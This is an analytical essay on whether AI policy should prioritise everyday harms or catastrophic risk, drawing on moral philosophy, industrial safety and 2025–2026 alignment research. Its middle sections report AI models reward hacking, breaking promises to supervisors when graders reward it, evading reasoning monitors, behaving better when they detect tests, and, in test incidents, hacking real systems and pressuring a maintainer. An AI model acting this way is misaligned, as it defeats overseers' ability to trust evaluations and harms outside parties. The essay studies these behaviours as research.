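In Curran's main example, a philanthropist can either pay to treat ten patients who would otherwise die or fund AI security research. The research would halve a one-in-a-million chance of a disaster that would kill all 100 million people in a country, saving 50 lives in expectation. But it would raise each inhabitant's chance of survival by only 1 in 2 million, while treatment would take each patient from certain death to almost certain survival.

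The ex post answer depends on how the deaths are connected. If the 100 million people faced independent risks, Arthur could expect the research to save about 50 of them, and those 50 strong claims would outweigh the patients' ten. But the disaster would kill either everyone or no one. Curran therefore counts 100 million complaints of death and discounts each by 99.99995%, because the research changes the probability so little. Each complaint is then much weaker than a patient's. Arthur also cannot tell the patients that he let them die to save 50 others, since he is almost certain that the research will save nobody.

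The discount is the most disputable part of this argument. A supporter of limited aggregation could first check whether the harms are comparable, then add them up, and only then apply the discount. Deaths are comparable, so the research would again count as saving 50 lives. Zameska goes further and interprets ex post contractualism as requiring us to consider the full outcome, however improbable.

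Curran replies with the example of a new flight path over an island with one inhabitant. It would save many passengers a lot of time but create a tiny chance that a plane would fall on the islander. If we compared the islander's death with a passenger's delay before discounting for probability, we could never allow the flights. Fried (2011) makes a similar point about contractualism as a whole in *Can Contractualism Save Us from Aggregation?*. Nearly all ordinary activity puts someone at risk, so a theory that never let small benefits to many people justify a risk of serious harm to one would forbid almost everything.

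### Does the argument apply to people alive now?

Arthur's 100 million people are already alive, so Curran's reasoning applies to any effort that lowers each person's risk very slightly. Floris (2026) argues instead that people in the distant future have less stringent rights than people alive today. That argument would not weaken anyone's claim to protection from a disaster in the next ten years.

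A living person's claim is stronger the more an effort lowers their risk. Arthur's donation lowers it by 1 in 2 million. If Shulman and Thornley are right, their $400 billion programme would lower each American's risk by about 1 in 1,800, making each claim about 1,100 times as strong as in Arthur's case. If AI had a 10% chance of killing everyone this decade and governments could remove a tenth of that risk, each person's risk would fall by one percentage point.

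Curran's test might then give a different answer, because Harry should cross the road at a one-in-a-million risk of death but could reasonably refuse at 1 in 100. Supporters of limited aggregation could therefore add up claims of that size, and with billions of people at risk, the total would be enormous. Non-aggregationists would still treat the ten patients.

In *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, Curran considers a case that is awkward for contractualists. A volcano has a 0.05% chance of killing all 10 million people in a city. An expensive engineering project could protect them, but the same money could cure one dying man, Donald. The project would save 5,000 lives in expectation, yet a contractualist apparently has to cure Donald. Curran agrees that this is hard to accept and suggests two ways to avoid this conclusion.

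The government could justify a whole programme instead of each project separately. If the yearly risk to a city is 0.05%, a programme that protected 100 such cities for 46 years would have about a 90% chance of saving at least one of them. Curran doubts that anyone could do the same for the far future, since each effort changes the odds so little. If each project had a separate 1 in 2 million chance of success, a programme would need about 4.6 million projects for a 90% chance that at least one succeeds. This approach would also let a government justify a useless project by adding it to a successful programme.

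Curran also suggests that it matters why the chance of saving lives is small. Engineers know that earthquake-resistant buildings work, and over a long enough period an earthquake will probably strike them, but we do not know whether our efforts to influence the far future will work at all.

The benefit of a precaution against an AI disaster may be uncertain because the threat might never arise or because the precaution might not work. If checks on DNA orders reliably stop dangerous ones, the main uncertainty is whether anyone will place such an order. Research on misalignment is harder to defend on the grounds that it would work if needed, because nobody knows which methods will control much more capable systems.

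Heikkinen thinks longtermists should argue against the limits on aggregation rather than work within them, because nearly all their projects offer people either small benefits or small chances of large ones. Curran is less sure which view to give up. We should not let a man die to spare any number of train passengers a delay, and we should be allowed to prevent disasters, but perhaps no moral theory can consistently support both judgements.

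### Which AI policies would each view support?

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government can afford only one of three measures:

- crisis support, which would save ten chatbot users who would otherwise almost certainly die
- a safer default, which would lower each of 100 million users' separate risks of a fatal mistake by 1 in 2 million
- disaster prevention, which would lower by 1 in 2 million the chance of a disaster that would kill the same 100 million people

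The safer default and disaster prevention would each save 50 lives in expectation.

| Moral view | Crisis support or safer default? | Crisis support or disaster prevention? | Safer default or disaster prevention? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full aggregation | Safer default | Disaster prevention | Equal |
| Contractualism or limited aggregation, ex ante | Crisis support | Crisis support | Equal |
| Contractualism or limited aggregation, ex post with Curran's discount | Safer default | Crisis support | Safer default |

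Only the ex post views in the last row favour widespread small harms over a disaster with the same expected deaths. Ex ante, contractualists and supporters of limited aggregation would help the ten users in crisis rather than choose the safer default or disaster prevention.

This can affect even standard examples of effective charity. Rethink Priorities' *If Contractualism, Then AMF* recommends that contractualists support the Against Malaria Foundation, which provides bed nets. But a net only slightly lowers each child's risk of death, so an ex ante contractualist who could cure one dying child with the same money should probably do that instead.

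Ex ante contractualism can also let minor harms outweigh deaths, which is what contractualists wanted to avoid. For someone with 40 years left to live, lowering the risk of death by 1 in 2 million adds about ten minutes to their life expectancy. If a company could instead save each of its 100 million users 15 minutes of wasted time, every user might prefer that, even though about 50 of them would die as a result.

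In a similar example from Curran, a pill would make a million people nauseous but save the one who would otherwise die. Each person would rather accept the one-in-a-million risk than take the pill. John calls this an "absolute prevention paradox", because giving everyone the pill is in nobody's interest beforehand but saves someone's life.

Ex ante contractualists object to a small benefit only when someone else has a much stronger claim on the same money. But there is nearly always a patient whom more government money would save, so a government that applied the view strictly would have little left for either safer chatbots or disaster prevention. Heikkinen explains that Frick avoids this by treating the strongest individual claim as only part of what makes an act right, so a large enough number of expected deaths can outweigh that claim.

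## Do small failures and disasters have the same causes?

A government could spend its whole AI budget on everyday harms and still prevent disasters if the same faults cause both. For example, a training method that teaches a chatbot to cheat on programming tasks might also teach a more powerful system to pursue aims its developers never intended. Changing the method would reduce both dangers, so how the government divides its budget would matter much less. If the causes differ, a fall in everyday harm is only weak evidence that the risk of catastrophe has fallen too, and it could make people overconfident.

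Small harms might also cause a disaster directly, by accumulating until governments, markets or power grids stop working. Reducing small harms would then help prevent disasters, even if no single fault caused both.

### When the average predicts the extremes

Rose's belief that whole populations move together rests largely on *The population mean predicts the number of deviant individuals* (1990), a study of 52 populations he published with a colleague, Day. The study compared each population's average with the share of people above a high threshold. The correlation, where 1 is a perfect match, was 0.97 for alcohol, 0.94 for body mass index, 0.85 for blood pressure and 0.78 for salt. Countries where the average person drank a lot also had many heavy drinkers. Rose and Day concluded that a population shares responsibility for its most extreme members.

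Part of the correlation is automatic, because heavy drinkers raise the average, just as obese people did in the Brazilian cities. The prediction also fails if the width of the distribution changes. The invented example below uses a bell curve of how badly an AI system behaves on different tasks, measured in standard deviations from the original average.

| Change | Moderate failures (more than 2 above the original average) | Extreme failures (more than 4 above it) |
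|---|---|---|
| None | 2.3% of tasks | 3.2 per 100,000 tasks |
| Average falls by 0.3 | 1.1% | 0.9 per 100,000 |
| Average falls by 0.3, standard deviation grows from 1 to 1.1 | 1.8% | 4.6 per 100,000 |

If the whole curve moves, moderate failures fall by half and extreme failures by nearly three quarters. If the curve also widens by a tenth, moderate failures still fall by a fifth, but extreme failures rise by almost half. A company that tracked only moderate failures would see progress in both cases.

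In medicine too, a treatment can reduce milder outcomes without reducing severe ones. Clofibrate, for instance, reduced non-fatal heart attacks but not fatal ones. Rose and Day also had an advantage that AI researchers lack, because normal and dangerous blood pressure are readings on the same scale. Nobody knows whether a chatbot's wrong answer and the loss of control over an AI system are degrees of one problem or two different problems.

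### Heinrich's triangle

Factory managers have relied on a similar idea since 1931, when Herbert William Heinrich of the Travelers Insurance Company published *Industrial Accident Prevention*. Heinrich reported that for every accident with a major injury, there were 29 with minor injuries and 300 with none. Safety specialists draw these figures as a triangle with the major accident at the top. Many have concluded that preventing minor accidents will also reduce the number of serious ones.

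Critics doubt both the figures and the conclusion. Heinrich worked from thousands of reports by supervisors, who generally blamed the workers and did not investigate deeper causes. A stable ratio also doesn't show that minor and major accidents have the same cause. A refinery might have 1,000 falls a year, one of them fatal, and ten gas leaks, two of them fatal. Halving the falls would cut accidents by almost half but deaths by only a sixth, while halving the leaks would cut deaths by a third and barely change the number of accidents.

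Heinrich's rule is more plausible within one type of accident than across types. Small leaks and large explosions can both result from corroded pipes, so replacing the pipes should reduce both, but it wouldn't prevent falls on slippery stairs.

### What BP's injury figures missed

On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured more than 170. BP then set up an independent panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state. The panel distinguished between personal safety and process safety (BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel, 2007). Personal safety covers slips, falls and vehicle accidents, which mostly hurt one worker at a time. Process safety covers leaks, corrosion, excess pressure and other conditions that can lead to fires and explosions.

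BP had considerably reduced personal injuries at its refineries, and the panel found that the injury figures gave the company "a false sense of confidence" about process safety. The panel also found that staff at each of BP's five American refineries had sometimes tolerated serious departures from safe practice. BP's management system did not ensure that the refineries met the company's own standards on time, including those for equipment inspections, critical alarms and near-miss investigations.

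The panel did not investigate the explosion itself, so its findings do not show which weaknesses caused it. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, which did investigate, blamed organisational and safety deficiencies at all levels of BP and asked the company to adopt new safety indicators.

Small events can still be useful warnings if they are of the right type. A record of leaks and failed alarms would have been a better guide to the risk of an explosion than a record of falls. A long period without an accident can add to the danger because "people can forget to be afraid," as Baker's panel wrote.

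An AI company that treats the share of wrong chatbot answers as a measure of catastrophic risk may be making BP's mistake. That depends on how AI models acquire their faults.

### Can one bad habit spread through a model?

Some experiments suggest that a small fault and a much broader one can have the same cause. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o (trained it further) on a small set of examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes and did not warn the user. Afterwards the model gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, including the opinion that AI should enslave humans. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a rate of such behaviour of about 20% in GPT-4o and 50% in the more capable GPT-4.1.

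*Knowingly Wrong* (2026) recounts that other researchers got the same effect by training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports instead of bad code. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training an open model on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. Bad medical advice is one of AI's ordinary harms, so in these experiments a common failure and a more general danger shared a cause.

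Researchers have also found part of the mechanism. While a model processes text, its internal state is a long list of numbers. Soligo and colleagues found that training on different kinds of bad examples shifted this state in nearly the same direction. Adding that direction to a well-behaved model made up to 50% of its answers misaligned, and removing it from a misaligned model removed the misalignment. In a later paper, they argued that models learn general misbehaviour because it is easier to learn than narrow misbehaviour.

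However, *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes large differences in the effect between test questions. Betley and colleagues also found that the effect disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The code was just as faulty, so the faults alone did not cause the misalignment. The model apparently learned something about the kind of assistant that would harm a user without saying so. Honest mistakes, such as an out-of-date voting deadline, may not teach a model this.

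### When training rewards cheating

AI companies sometimes reward cheating by accident, though they do not deliberately train their chatbots on bad financial advice. Much of a frontier model's training is reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores the model's attempts and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. Reward hacking is earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend. For example, a model might write a program that produces the answers to the grader's tests without solving the problem.

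In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model documents describing ways to cheat, then trained it on real programming tasks where cheating was possible. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also behaved worse in tests unrelated to cheating, including tests of whether it would undermine its developers' safety work.

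When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated at a high rate, but most of the broader, more serious misalignment disappeared. As with the code for a security class, how the training framed the behaviour seems to have mattered more than how often it occurred.

This remedy, called inoculation prompting, may be less complete than it looks. According to *Knowingly Wrong*, Dubiński and colleagues tested it and two others: mixing good examples with the bad ones, and training the model on harmless data afterwards. General tests did not detect the misalignment after any of the three, but the models still misbehaved when a prompt resembled their original training. A company that relied on the general tests would have wrongly believed it had solved the problem.

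Good behaviour may also spread from one area to others. *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) describes an OpenAI experiment in which rewarding models for traits such as truthfulness in realistic situations improved their results on several other tests of alignment. Samyani and Jozdien reproduced the main results with one open model but found much weaker effects with others. If the original finding holds up, training a model to be more truthful about everyday matters could make it safer in general.

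### Behaving well for the wrong reason

A model might also learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that, whatever its developers or users want. Researchers call this reward-seeking, which Meinke (2026) distinguishes from reward hacking in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*. An AI system for a boat-racing game learned to spin in circles because this scored points. It was reward hacking, but it had no concept of a grader. A model that could cheat on a test but doesn't, because it thinks the grader would probably catch it, is reward-seeking without reward hacking. Its behaviour is faultless, so counting failures would not reveal its motive.

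Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to detect the motive. Their method has three steps:

1. Make two copies of a model.
2. Train one copy on invented articles and textbooks which state that graders reward finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. Train the other copy on documents that state the reverse.
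3. Give both copies the same task and compare their behaviour. The more closely the difference follows the grader's supposed wishes, the more reward-seeking the model is.

Researchers tested versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but could not finish the work without the tool.

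| Version of o3 | Broke the promise if it believed graders reward finishing | Broke the promise if it believed graders reward honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty depended almost entirely on what it believed the grader wanted. The last row also shows how a company could be misled. The company could cut broken promises from 87% to 9% by convincing the late version that graders reward honesty, but the model would still be trying to please the grader. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the same work, Højmark and colleagues warn that training against misbehaviour may change only a model's beliefs about what earns a reward. Nobody knows how such a model would behave if it concluded that no grader was watching.

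Reward hacking and reward-seeking seem to be related. Højmark and colleagues tested an open OpenAI model that other researchers had trained to cheat. It shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 before that training. A second model, which had not learned to cheat as thoroughly, changed far less. Cheating on small tasks may therefore be a warning of reward-seeking, but the absence of cheating is not evidence of safety.

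*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the method behind the o3 result to Olmo 3, an open model whose developers have published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no such effect. Reward-seeking may depend on the model, or on the amount and kind of reinforcement learning it has had.

*Physics of RL* offers a possible explanation. In its simplified mathematical model, more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely, because a trick that works in only one type of task is of little use when there are thousands of types, whereas pleasing the grader works in all of them. If this is right, a company that trains its AI on more kinds of everyday task might reduce ordinary errors while increasing reward-seeking. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, Apollo Research, 2026) sets out a framework that could help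 researchers test such ideas by measuring which training pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning.

Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* connects this motive to catastrophe. It argues that today's cheating on tests increasingly resembles a general drive to do well in training and evaluation, and describes ways more capable systems with such a drive might take power away from humans. It calls its analysis speculative. The experiments show that small failures and a worrying motive can come from the same source, but no experiment has shown the motive leading to a disaster.

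### Fewer failures in tests

OpenAI's newest models show how the two kinds of risk can appear to diverge. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that both models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than GPT-6 Astra. They scored about the same on most other alignment tests. In two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles to their work, such as a missing file, though extra instructions in OpenAI's coding agent substantially reduced these omissions.

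GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of knowing it was being tested and was sometimes better at evading monitors that read its reasoning, according to the system card that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card*.

This makes the improvement hard to interpret. As an invented example, suppose a model acts improperly in 10% of the tasks it takes to be real and in none of those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 20% of tests, researchers will measure a rate of 8%. If the next version recognises 80% of tests, the measured rate will fall by three quarters, to 2%, but customers will still get improper actions in 10% of their tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra may really be better behaved, but the published rates can't show whether it is, because they come from tests.

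The problem is worse for AI than it was at BP. BP's injury figures were irrelevant to explosions, but they were accurate, since workers break arms whether or not anyone is collecting statistics. An AI model may fail less often because someone is counting its failures, so the figures themselves may be misleading.

### The 2026 test incidents as near misses

In the summer of 2026, several AI models broke into real computer systems during tests of their hacking ability. Anthropic disclosed four such cases in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September. The testers had told Claude models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had given the models internet access. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had recklessly discounted evidence that their environment was real,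 though it found no attempt at concealment in these four cases.

Other companies had similar incidents. CNN reported in August that a model from Meta had hacked another company during testing, and *The Indian Express* reported in September that Google's Gemini had broken into three. *Whoever Defines the Reward Defines the Intelligence* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a July test in which an OpenAI agent left an environment that should have been isolated and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had loosened its models' usual restrictions for the test.

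Observers disagree about what the incidents mean. Sam (2026), in *Tracing the rogue ideology of the frontier labs to their product choices*, describes two interpretations. One is that the companies' testing and network security were careless, and the other is that their models are close to escaping control. Both can be true, because a careless configuration gave the models access to real systems, and the models then used that access when they had reason to doubt that they were in a simulation.

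The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, was able to examine the second part more closely. In one of its own tests in July, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the person who maintained it. The institute said no harm resulted. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, published in October, describes replays of the scenario with changes. Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not make attacks less frequent, even though the model often said, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful. A simple misunderstanding about the simulation therefore cannot be the whole explanation. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested, which raises the same doubt as GPT-6.2 Astra's results.

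These incidents resemble the leaks in a refinery more than the falls. They did far less damage than a catastrophe would, but they involved an AI system acting against outsiders after safeguards had failed, as some catastrophes would. They can also show that safeguards depend on each other. Suppose a disaster requires a model to attempt something dangerous, a network barrier to fail and the staff not to notice. If each has an independent 1 in 100 chance, the chance of all three is 1 in a million. But if a single configuration error with a 1 in 100 chance disables both the barrier and the alarm that alerts staff, the chance of disaster rises to 1 in 10,000. Investigating a near miss can uncover such an error before it contributes to a disaster.

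As with incident databases, the number of cases is less useful, because the companies have not said how many tests ran without trouble.

Other everyday failures differ in how much they can reveal about disasters. The next table gives a rough judgement for four examples.

| Everyday failure | Likely cause | Disaster that might share the cause |
|---|---|---|
| A model cheats on a programming test | Training that rewards passing the grader's checks | Loss of control over a more capable model |
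| A chatbot agrees with a user's delusion | Training that rewards users' approval | Large-scale manipulation by systems that tell people what they want to hear |
| A test environment has an accidental internet connection | Careless security | Escape or theft of a dangerous model |
| A chatbot gives last year's voting deadline | Old information | None that is obvious |

Some disasters have no everyday counterpart. To cause a pandemic with AI, a malicious person would need a model with enough biological knowledge to help. Making the model's answers more accurate would not reduce this danger, and might increase it.

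### Can small harms add up to a catastrophe?

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, suggests a different connection. Kasirzadeh observes that most discussion of AI catastrophe assumes a "decisive" event. The standard example is a superintelligent system that only wants to make paperclips and destroys humanity to get more raw material. Kasirzadeh contrasts this with an "accumulative" catastrophe, in which many less severe disruptions weaken society over time, until some event sets off a collapse from which it cannot recover.

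| | Decisive catastrophe | Accumulative catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Source | One superintelligent system | Many AI systems, each with local effects |
| How the damage spreads | Quickly, into almost every part of society | Through particular areas, such as finance or the media, which then affect each other |
| How it develops | Each gain in power makes the next one easier | Society partly recovers from each disruption but becomes more fragile |

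Kasirzadeh illustrates the idea with an imagined world in 2040:

1. Fake videos and personalised propaganda become so common that people cannot agree on basic facts, and government surveillance destroys much of the remaining trust.
2. Automation eliminates nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, while AI trading systems make financial markets unstable.
3. An AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents.
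4. Markets crash, riots break out and faults in other AI systems disrupt hospitals and communications.
5. Governments cannot cooperate because of the distrust, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

A society with reliable news and stable markets might recover from a blackout that would be catastrophic if everyday harms had already weakened both. Those harms would cause the catastrophe by removing society's ability to cope with the shock.

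A simple model shows when this could happen. Suppose a society's resilience starts at 100 points and it collapses if resilience falls to 40. AI harms remove h points a year, and each year the society repairs a tenth of the damage it has accumulated. The damage then approaches a level where repairs equal new harm:

damage in the long run = h / 0.1

If h is 5, the damage levels off just below 50 points and the society survives, but if h is 7, the damage heads towards 70 and passes the fatal 60 in the 19th year. Cutting the yearly harm from 7 to 5, a reduction of less than a third, would therefore prevent the collapse. That would be a major success for a population strategy, and adding up the individual harms would not predict it.

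Smaller harms still matter in this model because they determine how large a shock the society can survive. With h at 5, resilience settles at 50 points, so a shock of 10 points is fatal. With h at 3, it settles at 70, and a shock must reach 30 points to be fatal. If shocks three times as large are a third as common, the lower rate of harm cuts the risk of collapse by two thirds. But this assumes that damage lasts long enough to accumulate. If the society repaired half of the damage each year, even an h of 7 would leave it with only 14 points of lasting damage.

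One objection Kasirzadeh considers is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. The reply is that today's world is far more interconnected, so a local crisis can quickly become global, as COVID-19 did. Interconnection makes a global crisis more plausible, but it doesn't show that the damage would be permanent. The pandemic disrupted nearly every country, but most institutions survived. Connections between countries can also help with recovery, since a country with working factories and power stations can send supplies to one without them.

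The other objection is that nobody can track so many interacting effects. Kasirzadeh responds that the theory's complexity is an advantage because it is realistic, and calls for monitoring and computer simulations to look for early signs of instability. However, a theory that accommodates almost any combination of harms is hard to test. Kasirzadeh acknowledges that researchers still lack methods to identify the dangerous thresholds or estimate the probability of collapse.

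The example also depends on events that would themselves be disasters, such as mass unemployment and a blackout across three continents. A government could try to prevent the cyberattack with a high-risk strategy. The scenario supports combining the two strategies more strongly than it supports the view that wrong answers and biased decisions alone could destroy civilisation.

### Losing influence without a disaster

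In *Gradual Disempowerment*, published in January 2025, Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe a catastrophe that needs neither a sudden shock nor an AI system that turns against its owners. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve human interests partly because they cannot function without people. AI could remove that dependence in five steps:

1. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. This gives ordinary people influence even where their formal rights are weak.
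2. AI becomes cheaper or better than people at more and more of these roles. Companies and countries that refuse to use it fall behind their competitors.
3. As people contribute less, they lose bargaining power. A strike has little effect if machines do the work, and a government that taxes AI companies has less reason to worry about its citizens' incomes.
4. Losses in one area lead to losses in others. Rich AI companies can influence laws, for example, and AI-produced media can change what voters want.
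5. Eventually people have too little influence to reverse the process, even if most of them would like to.

Countries that live on oil revenue are a partial precedent. Their governments depend less on taxing citizens, and many are undemocratic. But Norway was already a democracy before it found its large oil reserves, and it has remained one. Strong institutions may be able to protect people's influence after their labour becomes less important.

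One objection is that people would still own the companies and elect the governments, so if AI systems did what owners and voters asked, people could use them to defend their own interests. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that competition limits what owners and voters can safely choose, since a company that puts human workers first may go bankrupt. This answer is strongest for a single company or country. A large group of countries could agree on common rules, as countries have for some weapons and pollutants, but they would have to do so while their citizens still had enough influence to demand it.

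Another objection is that power would pass to the few people who control the AI systems, so humanity as a whole would not lose it. The difference might not matter much to everyone else, but it would matter for policy, because a government could use competition law or taxes against a small group of owners. Those measures would be less effective if no human was really in charge.

Kulveit's argument partly supports a population strategy, because the danger comes from pressure on nearly every company and government. But it does not support concentrating on everyday harms. Replacing a tax adviser with a cheaper and more accurate AI system helps the customer, so no incident database would record it. Fixing chatbots' mistakes could even lead companies to replace people faster, because they would trust the systems more.

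## Do the two aims compete for attention, money and law?

When one fault causes both small harms and disasters, fixing it serves both aims. But many other measures mainly serve one aim, such as auditing hiring software to protect job applicants or checking DNA orders to help prevent a pandemic. Supporters of each aim therefore often see the other as a rival for public attention, money and legislation.

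### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

The accusation that extreme AI scenarios distract from present harms became common in 2023, after leading AI researchers and executives signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. *Nature* responded with an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* quotes it along with a *Washington Post* article in which critics complained of an obsession with one kind of catastrophe. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI, argued that talk of hypothetical dangers diverts resources and legislators' attention from existing harms.

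A House of Lords committee took a similar view, though it did not rule out catastrophe. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that the committee called fears for human existence exaggerated and warned that they must not distract policymakers. The article criticizes both sides for paying too little attention to harms in poorer countries, such as misinformation in Kenya.

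Kasirzadeh adds in an article for Tech Policy Press that talk of extinction could discredit safety work as a whole. If the public thinks safeguards are only for extreme situations, and lawmakers think the subject sounds like science fiction, engineers who fix today's systems will find it harder to get support.

These critics claim that people worry less about present harms after hearing about extinction, and that governments, funders and journals neglect present harms as a result. Researchers have tested the first claim much more directly than the second.

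### Three experiments with headlines

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people, each of whom took part in only one. The researchers recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

Three of the four groups read five headlines with short introductions: one group read about existential risks, one about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and one about AI's benefits. The control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ between groups in subject but not in tone.

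Everyone then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, or how large their impact would be. The table shows how the existential headlines changed these ratings.

| What people rated | Experiment and scale | Change in rating | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February, 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | June, 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
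| | June, 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | February, 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | June, 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June, 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact of immediate harm | May, 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June, 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | May, 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June, 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

A p-value is the chance of a result at least this large if the headlines had no effect. The adjustment matters because the researchers registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests, three or four would fall below the usual 0.05 threshold by luck.

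Only one of the seven results for immediate harm was a fall. In May, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points out of ten lower, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The larger June experiment found a slight rise. Its unadjusted p-value implies a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way, so a fall of more than 0.2 points is unlikely. In June, people also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

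The experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make the public complacent about bias or misinformation, but much weaker evidence about legislators and funders. Participants could give every danger the highest rating, whereas a parliamentary committee with limited time cannot hear witnesses on everything. Participants also answered soon after reading five headlines, while an official may hear the same message for years. In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes concludes only that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" reduce alertness to present ones. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also notes that the findings leave open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and expertise.

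### Did institutions change the subject?

Existential risk received unusually heavy news coverage in the spring of 2023, which allows a rough check of whether it draws attention away from other AI harms. Google searches for "AI ethics" and "algorithmic bias" increased afterwards, while searches for autonomous weapons fell. A simple statistical model of the search data estimated that interest in existential risk had close to zero effect on most of the other searches, with a moderate fall for copyright and a moderate rise for the Algorithmic Justice League. The model assumed that no hidden factor affected both kinds of search, which is doubtful.

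Critics of present-day AI also continued to receive funding. In August 2023, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League a three-year grant of $1.33 million, compared with a five-year grant of $0.57 million in 2021. That October, President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as catastrophic dangers.

The UK's AI Safety Summit in November fits the critics' account better. Three of its four discussions of risk covered subjects related to existential risk, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers explained that other international and national bodies were already working on the wider harms.

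*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) goes through the distraction argument premise by premise and finds it largely unsupported, because attention to present harms had often grown alongside talk of extinction. But interest in every aspect of AI soared after ChatGPT appeared, so present harms might have received even more attention if nobody had mentioned extinction. Narayanan once made the distraction argument but has since said it was wrong and that campaigners on the two sides have often benefited from each other's work.

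Extinction does not dominate academic research on AI safety. Kasirzadeh and a colleague reviewed 383 peer-reviewed papers on AI safety published up to November 2023, and only a very small fraction dealt explicitly with extinction. About two thirds of the papers proposed or tested practical remedies. News reporting concentrates on tangible harms even more than research does, according to *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025).

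Experts' worries are spread across both kinds of harm. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to choose the three areas that concerned them most for 2025–2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 27%, followed by the centralisation of power with 24% and disinformation with 22%.

### Which message makes people act?

Some people who fear a catastrophe now think campaigners should talk about it less. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. Each person saw four messages at a time, chose the most and least compelling, and repeated this 15 times. Messages about jobs did best, and those about children also did well. Messages about existential risk came last overall, but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

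The method made people rank the messages, so one theme had to come last even if every message was persuasive. People may also prefer a message without acting on it. In Trippenbach and colleagues' focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but often saw retraining as their own responsibility rather than a political matter.

A British trial from March 2026 came closer to measuring action. *extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports that Social Change Lab randomly assigned 3,467 adults to read about different AI harms. On an index of willingness to act, environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation. The extinction message scored poorly in both countries, but the most effective message differed between them, so campaigners can't assume that one present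 harm will work everywhere. Extinction's low score resembles Rose's difficulty with health education, which also offered people only a slightly lower chance of dying.

Politicians may respond differently from the public. According to the same article, a three-person team at the campaign group ControlAI persuaded more than 100 British parliamentarians to back AI safety measures by warning of extinction. Campaigners could therefore use different arguments for different audiences, as long as the resulting law addresses the danger they care about. The article cites Britain's Online Safety Act as a hopeful precedent, since it grew out of public anger about harm to children and has since expanded. But a law about online content does not require anyone to test whether a model can help build a weapon.

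### Who pays for what?

The best current figures for funding of work on catastrophic AI risk come from Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which lists the main charitable funders of AI safety. Its entries add up to about $570 million in 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion in 2026. One funder, Coefficient Giving, accounts for over half of the 2026 total.

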